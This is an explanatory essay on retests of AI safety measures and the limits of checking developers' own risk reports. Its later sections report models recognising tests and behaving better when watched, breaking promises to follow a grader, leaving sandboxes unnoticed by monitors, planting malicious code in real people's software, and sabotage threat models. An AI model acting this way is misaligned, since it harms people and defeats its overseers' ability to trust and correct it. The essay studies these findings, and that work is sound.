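Casper also led a review, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). It found that the inventors of a defence often report that it survives thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, while outside teams find that the best defences last for only several hundred steps.

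That comparison counts steps on one side and examples on the other. A step usually involves many examples. At 64 examples per step, 300 steps would use 19,200 examples, so the two findings could describe the same durability. Hossain and colleagues repeat the comparison with steps on both sides, which makes the gap look bigger than the review supports. For TAR the gap is real, because its inventors claimed thousands of steps.

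### Removing dangerous knowledge, or never teaching it

"Unlearning" methods try to remove knowledge from a model. One of the best known, RMU, came from the team that built the WMDP benchmark. Tamirisa and colleagues found that RMU cut the biosecurity score from 70.5% to 31.2%, but that fine-tuning brought the average back to 57.7% or 64.9%, depending on the table. The review found that fine-tuning undid the best unlearning methods within dozens of steps.

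Many of these retests appear in papers that introduce a rival method. For example, Tamirisa and colleagues compared their method, TAR, with 12 others. Such a team has a reason to set up the older methods carelessly, or at least little reason to make them work as well as possible. But some of the TAR team had also worked on RMU, and several independent teams have reported similar failures, so poor set-up is unlikely to explain all the failures.

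O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to avoid the problem by never teaching the model the knowledge. They searched every document in the training data for terms on a list and removed the documents that contained two or more of them, about 8% of the total. Then they trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without the filter.

The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered ones on the biology of weapons and just as well on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text. O'Brien and colleagues said this beat the existing safeguards by more than a factor of ten. They also reported that filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it, and that no combination of defences they tried withstood every attack.

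In the same paper, O'Brien and colleagues retested a finding by Anthropic researchers, who had shown in a small demonstration that training a model on false documents could replace its knowledge of a subject. O'Brien's team tried this on a larger scale and found no convincing improvement over filtering alone. They suspected that their false documents were too disconnected to teach the model a consistent set of wrong beliefs, so the idea may still work with better documents.

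In October 2026, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, by Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, challenged the main result. Rosati's own safeguard, RepNoise, had fared badly in an earlier retest. The study fine-tuned a filtered and an unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance* and measured how quickly each learned to answer the biosecurity questions. It then repeated the comparison after a technical change to one of the models that did not affect its answers before fine-tuning.

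| Version of the test | Filtered model, unseen questions | Unfiltered model, unseen questions |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 45.3% | 60.0% |
| Filtered model changed | 54.0% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered model changed | 45.3% | 42.7% |

The filtered model learned more slowly without the change, as O'Brien and colleagues had found, but the change reduced or eliminated this advantage. Rosati and colleagues concluded that the original resistance was an artefact of how the models' weights were arranged.

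Their claim that the advantage vanished goes further than their data. It is based on the questions used for fine-tuning, where the two models scored almost the same (69.3% and 68.9%). On unseen questions, which better show what a model has learned, the gap shrank from about 15 points to 6. They ran each version only three times, so the remaining 6 points could be due to chance or a real advantage.

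The retest also used different training material and ran for 293 steps instead of 10,000, so it can't show which model would be ahead after thousands of steps. Later in the paper, Rosati and colleagues limit their conclusion to these runs and this amount of fine-tuning. They did establish that a model's slow start is poor evidence that missing knowledge is holding it back, since an unfiltered model can be made to start just as slowly.

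Other studies suggest the benefit of filtering depends on what the developer filters out. The review found that removing material on a whole field of science tends to give lasting protection, while removing toxic language or a narrow scientific topic does not. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that relatively little fine-tuning reversed the effects of filtering in models trained on protein sequences instead of text.

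*No Safe Dose* (2026) found that filtering made an image generator safer at first, but later training, even on safe images, made it less safe again. It recommended treating filtering as a starting point.

These are tests of whether filtering works elsewhere, so they leave open whether O'Brien and colleagues were right about their own models.

Filtering has since become the baseline for newer methods. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined it with training that suppresses the unwanted knowledge during the model's initial training. In a model with a billion weights, fine-tuning then needed more than 20 times as much medical text to restore the knowledge as it did after filtering alone. Like TAR's result in 2024, this is a striking first result from the method's inventors, and it comes from a fairly small model.

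### Sparse autoencoders and the simpler alternative

While a model runs, its internal state consists of long lists of numbers that people can't interpret directly. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few "features" from a large set, and many of these features seem to match recognisable ideas. Safety researchers hoped to use these features to detect, for example, when a user intends harm.

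In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind described sparse autoencoders as an effective way to find interpretable features and presented a better version of them. Their team listed applying the technique to larger models as one of its two main goals.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from the same team retested whether the features helped to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training data. Sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers that work directly on the model's internal numbers and need very little computation. The team then lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders, citing this result and similar work elsewhere.

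*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) covered a wider range of classification tasks. Sparse autoencoders sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods did not consistently improve results. Rajamanoharan was also an author of this study, as was Neel Nanda, who had worked on the 2024 paper.

Some of these researchers had published more encouraging results a few months earlier. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they called the new ones "substantially more negative". They wrote that sparse autoencoders had repeatedly looked promising, but the advantage disappeared once the researchers worked hard to find a strong simple method for comparison. They added that they had really wanted sparse autoencoders to perform better.

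The result here depended on the choice of comparison, as it did for complaints in Rialto. A measure can look good compared with no measure or a weak alternative without improving on what people could already do. Kantamneni and colleagues noted that several earlier positive studies had each examined a single example, with comparisons of varying quality.

The 2025 studies don't directly contradict the 2024 paper's claim, which was about finding interpretable features. They tested whether those features were useful for particular tasks, and Kantamneni and colleagues said that sparse autoencoders might still be useful for other tasks.

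*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), a later study that bears on the original claim, tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Real models may be easier or harder than artificial data, but researchers can't run the same check on them because nobody knows their true features.

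### Measures that held up better

*Inoculation prompting* is a way to train a model on flawed data without the model picking up the flaws. If useful training examples also show the assistant behaving badly, a company can add an instruction during training that explicitly asks for the bad behaviour. The model learns to connect the behaviour with the instruction and seldom shows it once the instruction is gone.

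*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reported that the unwanted traits very rarely appeared by default after such training. The same paper found that the traits were not really gone. In one experiment, some instructions brought the bad behaviour back fairly easily.

Three papers from late 2026 support both findings. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) introduced a new method but found that an older one, inoculation prompting, did better. It concluded that the new method was at best an addition to the older one. Researchers usually report that their own new method wins, so this result is unusually good evidence for inoculation prompting.

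*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tried the technique in six settings, with three training runs in each. Leaving the instruction out of a small set of examples known to be clean helped the model, on average, keep more of the good behaviour and show less of the bad. The benefit varied, and in one setting a simple version of the change made the bad behaviour more common.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) confirmed the limitation, concluding that the technique makes a behaviour less common by default but that the behaviour can still be elicited. The study covered only two behaviours in one family of models, but the original paper had found the same limitation.

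The claim for inoculation prompting held up under retesting partly because it was modest. TAR's inventors claimed that a determined attacker could not easily undo their safeguard, so a failure in one run out of five was strong evidence against that claim. The claim for inoculation prompting was about what a model does by default, and occasional failures weaken that kind of claim much less.

A retest of methods for making models more truthful was also partly positive. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reran several of these methods under their original conditions, as far as possible. Most results went in the same direction as the published ones, but no method fully matched its published results.

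A method called FLAME did better in the retest than in its published results on its main test, the accuracy of short biographies. Its inventors had also claimed that it made the model no less helpful, but the retest did not support this. The retesters had to use a different AI model to judge helpfulness because the original was no longer available, which may explain some of the difference. The released version of another method, FactAlign, improved on the unmodified model, as its inventors had said.

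Two other methods did less well, but the retests were incomplete. For FAITH, the retesters used four of the five training stages and found gains on two of four datasets, and the gains were much smaller on average than published. They gave FactGRPO only a tenth of the original training and said their result applied only to that amount.

### Why the table can't give a failure rate

| Measure | First result | Retested by | What the retest found |
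|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | Weapons-related knowledge stayed low on average after fine-tuning | Qi and colleagues | Published scores within range, but worst runs restored most of the knowledge, and other abilities suffered badly |
| RepNoise | Over 90% of harmful questions refused after fine-tuning | Qi and colleagues | Published figures within range, but worst runs at two of three settings removed the protection |
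| Ten defences, including TAR | Resistance to fine-tuning, tested in different ways | Hossain and colleagues | None robust to the full set of attacks, some useful against a weaker one |
| Filtering of training data | Resistance to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning | Rosati and colleagues | Advantage shrank or vanished in a much shorter test |
| Training on false documents | Worked in a small demonstration | O'Brien and colleagues | No convincing gain over filtering alone |
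| Sparse autoencoders | Found interpretable features | Smith and colleagues, Kantamneni and colleagues | No consistent advantage over simpler methods |
| Inoculation prompting | Unwanted traits rare by default, but recoverable | Three papers from 2026 | Both findings held up |
| FLAME | More accurate, no less helpful | *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* | Accuracy held up, helpfulness did not |
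| FactAlign | More accurate | *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* | Held up |

Most rows describe a measure that did worse than its inventors reported, but this doesn't mean that most AI safety measures fail. Researchers tend to retest claims that are famous, bold or doubtful. They also have more reason to publish when a measure fails, because breaking a safeguard is a clear result. When an outside team can't break one, readers can't tell whether the safeguard is strong or the team didn't try hard enough, so the team may not bother to write it up.

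Some selection works the other way, because inventors can drop a measure that performs badly in their own tests before anyone outside hears of it. When Kantamneni and colleagues looked for earlier reports that sparse autoencoders did not help with practical tasks, they found surprisingly few. Unreported failures would make published measures look better than the average idea, but they don't affect how often a published measure passes a retest.

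Nobody appears to have measured that rate for AI safety. The closest attempts are the study of factuality methods and *TamperBench*, which each put a group of measures through the same process and reported the results for all of them. But each covers one narrow type of measure, and the retesters chose which ones to include.

Measuring how often published AI safety measures hold up when retested would take a project like the one that found a 55% success rate in the social and behavioural sciences. Researchers would have to choose which measures to retest before anyone knew the results, and publish every result. They would also have to decide in advance what counts as success, because FLAME passes if the criterion is accuracy but fails if the model must stay as helpful as before.

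## How far can AI developers' reports on their own models be checked?

Outsiders could retest TAR and RepNoise on the inventors' own models. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can do the same with those companies' strongest models, because the companies keep the weights private, sell access over the internet and use some models only internally. The models also change quickly. Anthropic went from Claude Mythos 5 to 5.1 to 5.2 between June and November 2026, so by the time anyone examines a claim, the company may have replaced the model it describes.

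### Three kinds of check

An outsider can read the developer's report and ask whether its evidence supports its conclusion. This can expose a weak argument, but not an unflattering result that the developer left out. With the developer's permission, an outsider can also see evidence withheld from the public, although the developer still chose what to measure and how. Outsiders can also run their own tests, which don't rely on the developer's measurements but cover only what the testers thought to try on the version of the model they could use.

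In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The review combined public evidence, non-public evidence from Anthropic and METR's own measurement of how long a task the model could complete (METR, 2026).

But even METR can examine a company's strongest models only if the company gives it access.

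### When a model recognises the test

None of these checks is worth much if the model behaves differently during tests. This can happen because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Sometimes the model's written reasoning mentions that the task may be a test, and sometimes researchers can find the awareness only by examining the model's internal state. Awareness makes a test misleading only if it changes what the model does.

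Police trials have a milder form of the same problem. Rialto's officers may have behaved differently because they knew they were in a trial. They knew this on both camera and control shifts, so comparing the two would cancel out much of the effect, but comparing the trial with the year before would not.

Comparing a new AI model with an older one is more like the before-after comparison. The new model's measured misconduct could be lower because training improved its behaviour or because it learned to recognise tests better.

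Body cameras are supposed to work by making officers aware that they may be watched, and that remains true after the trial ends because the cameras keep running. But if a model behaves well only when it detects signs of testing or monitoring, its test results give no reason to expect good behavior in ordinary use, unless it detects such signs there too.

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, trained models against covert behaviour, in which a model hides what it is doing from the people it works for. Covert behaviour fell sharply in their tests, but the researchers worried that the models had recognised the tests. They could not tell from the size of the fall whether the models had become honest or better at spotting tests, because either change could have produced it.

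In 2026 the two organisations published a closely related study, which the Chinese outlet 钛媒体 described in *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026). They wanted to know whether a model does the right thing because its developers want it to, or because it expects a reward from the grader, the automated system that scores its answers. In normal training the grader rewards what the developers want, so both motives lead to the same behaviour.

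The researchers separated the motives by training two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One copy learned that the company's leaders valued honesty but that the grader rewarded finishing the task, even by lying. The other learned the reverse. The researchers used training because the model might have taken such statements in a prompt as a sign of a test. Each copy was then given a programming task that required editing a certain file, and had to promise a supervisor not to edit it.

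A version of OpenAI's o3 model from late in training broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. At least in this task, the model therefore followed the grader much more than the company's leaders.

This makes the worry about the 2025 result more credible, but it doesn't show how much of the earlier fall was real, because the new study measured something else. That study also created a conflict between leaders and grader that developers try to avoid. Outsiders could repeat the experiment on the other two models in the study, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, which anyone can download, but not on that version of o3.

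### Does awareness make models look better or worse?

An experiment on a newer model needed no special access. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Anthropic's Fable 5.2 days after its release, in an environment built to tempt models into taking an illegitimate shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

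Fable 5.2 also did very well on a larger set of such traps, cheating in about 10% of runs on average, compared with about 30% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5. But it cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had an unintended flaw. We would expect this contrast from a model that had learned to recognise traps, but the evidence includes only one ordinary task. peralice did the work in a couple of days, chose the wording that had been most revealing in earlier experiments, and called the results very tentative.

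However, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) uses OpenAI's own data to compare how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six made the safe choice more often in real use than in comparable tests.

Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose shifted its success rate in one direction and telling it a false purpose shifted it in the other. The gap between tests and real use was also largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. For example, a model might mistake a warning for part of a puzzle and try to get around it.

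The two findings are compatible because the sentence used with Fable 5.2 not only announced a test but also revealed that it was about behaviour, which is close to revealing its purpose. Together, the findings suggest that a test can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is, depending on what the tester seems to want.

Outsiders can repeat the Fable experiment if they pay for the computing. Only OpenAI has the records of real use needed to repeat its comparison, and its researchers decided which real situations were comparable to the tests.

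Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that the evaluation awareness of Chinese models rose from near zero to close to American levels within a few months.

### Anthropic's case that the risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) made the much broader claim that there was a low risk of a model with powerful access inside an organisation misusing that access in ways that could later lead to catastrophe, for instance by altering the results of safety research. The report covered models up to 15 July, including Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" that was slightly more capable overall.

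In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) had earlier called the risk very low but not fully negligible. In August Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low", though it thought the evidence might still support "very low".

Nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened, so the 186-page report relies on a chain of arguments. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains them step by step. Anthropic listed eight ways a misaligned model could do severe harm, including holding back effort on safety research, hiding back doors in code for future models, and copying its own weights to outside computers. It then argued that dangerous misalignment was unlikely and that the company would probably stop most kinds before they did catastrophic harm.

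Most of this depends on the report's first claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine Anthropic's oversight methods. If the claim is true, the fact that nobody has seen severe misalignment is good evidence that there isn't any.

How much weight a clean result deserves depends on how often the checks would catch a misaligned model. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model has a 10% chance of being severely misaligned. If Anthropic's checks would detect severe misalignment 95% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 0.6%. If they would detect it only 20% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 8%.

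A later step has a similar weakness. Anthropic argued that a misaligned model would probably make several harmful attempts, and that monitoring would catch at least one. If monitors catch 30% of attempts and a model makes five, the chance of catching at least one is 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). But that figure assumes that each attempt's chance of being caught is independent of the others. A model that found one blind spot and used it every time could make all five attempts without being caught.

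Many of these weak points appear in the report itself. Its list of limitations says that covert capabilities may be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than Anthropic believes. Anthropic also acknowledged that deliberate underperformance is hard to detect, and that it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of a July incident in which Mythos 5 attacked real people's software during a government test.

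### What METR's review added

METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included evidence withheld from the public. They therefore checked that evidence but ran no new tests. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* describes itself as relatively lightweight.

Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

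Examples withheld from the public report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader who saw only the public report would probably have trusted the monitoring too much.

METR's reason for agreeing matters as much as its agreement, because safety that comes from limited capabilities disappears as models improve. In June, METR (2026) had already tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations.

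Based partly on information from Anthropic, METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Those tests covered research and software, so they are only indirect evidence of whether the model could carry out sabotage. Because Model 2 was unreleased, the public could not test it.

METR has not endorsed all of Anthropic's conclusions. A separate part of the company's February 2026 report argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's reviewers, who had seen non-public material, did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion (*Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*).

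The reviewers were more positive about the same part of the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### A 92% fall in leaving the sandbox

Anthropic's November 2026 results for Mythos 5.2 look more like the Rialto figures, because they compare rates of a specific kind of misconduct. Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a model can reach, and counted the scenarios in which a model used credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security reported the figures in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

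| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside credentials or files |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The 92% fall from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if Anthropic had used only 32 scenarios per model, the counts would have been about 12 and 1, and the rough formula would give an interval of 0.01 to 0.64 for their ratio.

The bigger concern is that models may recognise when they are being tested (evaluation awareness). Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than the company's other recent models, and that this made the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

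The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, found that a pre-release version of the model considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. AISI published this finding in December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 gave the same figure in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

A model can consider the possibility that it is being evaluated without believing it or acting on it. Anthropic has a stricter measure, in which investigators examine the model's internal state for signs of awareness and an AI judge decides whether that awareness shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that, by this measure, awareness affected 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5.

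cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. This is a fair criticism, and it took only a careful reading of Anthropic's published document to make it.

A worst case shows what is at stake. Suppose that awareness always stops Mythos 5.2 from leaving the sandbox, and that Mythos 5 was never aware of a test. All of Mythos 5.2's misconduct would then come from the scenarios in which it suspected nothing, and its rate in those would be

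3.1% ÷ (1 − 0.43) ≈ 5.4%

if awareness affected 43% of scenarios, or

3.1% ÷ (1 − 0.96) ≈ 78%

if it affected 96%. On the lower figure, nearly all of the improvement over Mythos 5 survives. On the higher one, Mythos 5.2 would be worse than its predecessor. The improvement would disappear if awareness affected about 92% of scenarios.

The worst case is too pessimistic, because a passing thought about being in a test probably doesn't stop misconduct every time, and Mythos 5 also often suspected that its surroundings were artificial. Both percentages also come from tests other than the sandbox test. Some of the improvement is probably real, but misconduct in ordinary use could have fallen by much less than 92%. Anthropic could narrow the range by running the same scenarios with and without obvious signs of a test.

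### Escapes that a monitor misses

AISI also ran its own sandbox experiment on the pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards switched off. Researchers had models try to leave a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked the models' actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

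AISI's 45% is consistent with Anthropic's 3.1%, because a model can become more skilled and also less inclined to misbehave. AISI measured how well a model can escape unnoticed when it tries, while Anthropic's figure is closer to a measure of how often it leaves without being asked.

The 45% also leaves out the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so the model escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.45 × 0.36). Excluding refusals makes sense for measuring skill, but quoting the 45% alone exaggerates how often the model escaped. According to 凤凰网, the monitor also caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

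This evidence concerns a later model, but it weakens the case Anthropic made in August, which relied on monitors noticing covert misconduct. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report on AISI's findings, that many of the properties that allow models to be monitored were weakening, some faster than expected. For example, a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can't catch what the model doesn't write down, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed no written working to solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes.

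### Should a failed test count for more than a passed one?

The July incident that Anthropic had not yet fully reviewed happened during an AISI test of Mythos 5's hacking skills. The model tried to attack people unconnected to the test by planting malicious code in software they used or maintained. AISI researchers later recreated the situation in a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model's reasoning often included invalid arguments that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

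They recommended that evaluators treat misconduct in a test as important evidence even when the model seems to think the situation isn't real. In July the model's targets were real, so a belief that they were simulated didn't protect anyone. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model suspects a test, because it may be trying to pass. The OpenAI comparison is a reason not to give misconduct in tests too much weight, since models that misunderstand a test can fail it in ways they wouldn't in real use.

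Newer Claude models attacked less often when researchers replayed the incident. Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether better training or greater awareness of the test explained the drop, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). People who run their own tests can confirm that a measured rate fell and still disagree about why.

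### Why developers withhold evidence

The most detailed recent example of a developer withholding evidence comes from METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had extensive access to internal data, but Anthropic could remove non-public information from what METR published. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

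That reason is partly commercial, since a company doesn't want to teach its rivals how to work faster. It is also about safety, because publishing methods that speed up AI research could make the risks arrive sooner. Both concerns are reasonable, but the public can't tell whether the company removed only what they required. METR did keep the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material.

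Anthropic's control over METR's published text varied from one piece of work to the next.

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR worked from | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and a few tests over 10 business days | Could edit the summary, which METR then approved |
| Review of the misalignment case, October | The internal risk report only | Could veto or redact, but redacted nothing |
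| Assessment of research speed, November | Extensive non-public data | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the most informative evidence |

METR (2026) disclosed that it worked without pay on the September evaluation. That removes one reason to please a developer, but METR still needs the developer's cooperation for its next evaluation. The changes made to the October review after Anthropic's comments were minor and did not alter any conclusions.

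In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued for publishing as much of the underlying evidence as possible. She wrote that outside scientists will have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but shouldn't also have to trust their judgement on hard scientific questions. Readers of the November assessment have to rely on METR's judgement in this way, because much of the evidence that Anthropic removed could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

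Cotra also pointed out that published evidence lets people judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring friendly ones. Rival companies could also learn safety methods from it, which social and legal obstacles make hard to exchange privately. She accepted that some redactions are unavoidable. METR itself did not publish the prompts or code behind its investigation of a hacking incident involving OpenAI's models.

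Anthropic has since given METR more access. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff would be able to use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessment team, with company hardware and a place to work. Anthropic would have no veto over the publication of their risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. But the right to redact can matter as much as a veto, and Anthropic removed the evidence about its research speed from an assessment that METR published three weeks later.

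## How much should an early, developer-reported result count?

Most people who read a developer's safety report can't retest the model or see the evidence the company withheld, but they still have to decide how much to believe the headline figure. Statisticians have a standard way to discount a surprising result. The Rialto trial is a good test case for it, because later trials show roughly how much readers should have discounted its result.

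### Discounting Rialto's result

The method combines a result with a prior, which describes how large an effect seemed plausible before the data were collected. A sceptical prior for body cameras might be a bell curve centred on no effect, with a standard deviation of 0.2 on the logarithmic scale. Under this prior, there is a 95% chance that the effect is between a 32% fall in police use of force and a 48% rise.

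Rialto's rate ratio has a logarithm of −0.734, with a standard error of 0.429. The prior and the result count in proportion to their precision, so the result's share of the weight is

0.2² ÷ (0.2² + 0.429²) ≈ 0.179

Because the prior's centre is zero, the combined estimate is that share of the original result:

0.179 × −0.734 ≈ −0.131

This converts back to a ratio of 0.88, so the 52% fall shrinks to about 12%, fairly close to the 7% average that Lum and colleagues later found.

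How much an early result should count depends heavily on the prior, as the table shows. The prior in the last row is based on the 16% fall in crime that fixed cameras had produced, the closest evidence the Rialto researchers had.

| Prior | Weight on Rialto's result | Best guess for Rialto | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect, standard deviation 0.2 | 18% | 12% fall | 39% fall to 25% rise |
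| No effect, standard deviation 0.3 | 33% | 21% fall | 51% fall to 27% rise |
| 16% fall, standard deviation 0.2 | 18% | 24% fall | 47% fall to 8% rise |

Reasonable people could therefore have disagreed by a factor of two in 2013, though none of these priors gives an estimate near 52%. The close match between 12% and the later average is partly luck. Nobody had a particular reason to pick 0.2 over 0.3, and the effects in later studies varied by about 0.3.

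These figures all estimate the effect in Rialto. A police chief in another city needed a further discount, because cities differ. Let the 0.2 now describe doubt about the average effect across departments, and add 0.3 for how far a single department's effect tends to be from that average. Rialto's share of the weight becomes

0.2² ÷ (0.2² + 0.3² + 0.429²) ≈ 0.127

and the expected fall elsewhere is about 9%. The extra term makes little difference here, because chance was already the bigger problem in a trial with 25 incidents. In AI tests it is usually the other way round.

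### Thousands of prompts, one setting

Suppose a company sends 5,000 harmful requests to its chatbot with and without a new filter. The chatbot gives 1,000 harmful answers without the filter and 100 with it, a ratio of 0.1. The rough formula gives a standard error of 0.105 and an interval from 0.08 to 0.12.

Sampling error gives almost no reason to discount a test this large. Even the sceptical prior for cameras would only reduce the estimated fall from 90% to 84%. That prior would be a poor choice here, because a 90% fall is practically impossible under it, whereas software changes sometimes eliminate a fault altogether. A wider prior, with a standard deviation of 1, leaves the estimate at 90%.

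The doubt has to come from transfer, meaning whether the same fall would appear with the next model, with real users or under ordinary conditions. Call the standard deviation of the effect between settings τ. With the more open prior, the result's share of the weight is

1² ÷ (1² + τ² + 0.105²)

| Variation between settings (τ) | Best guess for a new setting | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% fall | 92% fall to 87% fall |
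| 0.3, as for cameras | 88% fall | 95% fall to 72% fall |
| 0.5 | 84% fall | 96% fall to 39% fall |
| 1 | 68% fall | 97% fall to 3.5 times as many harmful answers |

With τ at 1, the best guess would still be 68% if the company tested ten times as many requests. But if it divided its original 5,000 requests among five different settings and found the same average effect, the best guess would rise to 85%. Five results would also give some idea of how large τ is, which a single result can't.

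Nobody appears to have estimated τ for AI safety measures in general, but peralice's experiment with Anthropic's models gives a hint. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut 40% less often than Fable 5.1 without the sentence about a benchmark, and 87% less often with it. Those two reductions are consistent with a τ of about 1. But that figure rests on only two conditions, and because peralice picked wording that was likely to matter, the typical variation is probably smaller.

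In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a study of AI in policing, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that findings about a general-purpose model carry over poorly from one use to another because the model has no fixed task and often no agreed standard of success. A face-matching system, by contrast, does the same task wherever a police force installs it, so results from one force are some guide to results at the next. Relins and Birks recommend that police pause operational use of general-purpose models until adequate evidence exists.

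This is a good argument for a larger τ, but not for any particular value. It also applies less to a filter against one well-defined kind of request than to a model that summarises intelligence or writes witness statements.

The calculation also doesn't account for who ran the test. In education, developers' studies found effects 1.7 times as large as independent studies of the same programmes. If AI developers exaggerated by the same factor on the logarithmic scale, a reported fall of 90% would really be a fall of 74%. The 1.7 comes from a different field and a different scale, so this example only shows that the correction could matter.

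### Where the comparison with cameras holds

The Rialto result deserves less weight because police trials can go wrong in known ways, and several of the same problems affect AI tests. People with a stake in the result run many of the tests. AI developers usually have a larger stake than Rialto's police chief, because they sell the product they are testing and he did not sell cameras.

Studies in both fields also measure proxies for the outcomes that matter. Police trials count the force that officers report, and AI tests count the answers that a grader marks as harmful. Relins and Birks cite an experiment by Rein in which AI-written programs that passed automatic checks were often still unfit for use. It should be easier to check whether a program works than whether an answer would help someone build a weapon, so a fall in answers marked harmful may be a rather loose guide to a fall in harm.

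Officers in a trial know that researchers are watching, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, so both may behave differently than they would otherwise. In calculating the discount, this problem counts towards τ, not the standard error, so a developer can't reduce it by adding more prompts of the same kind.

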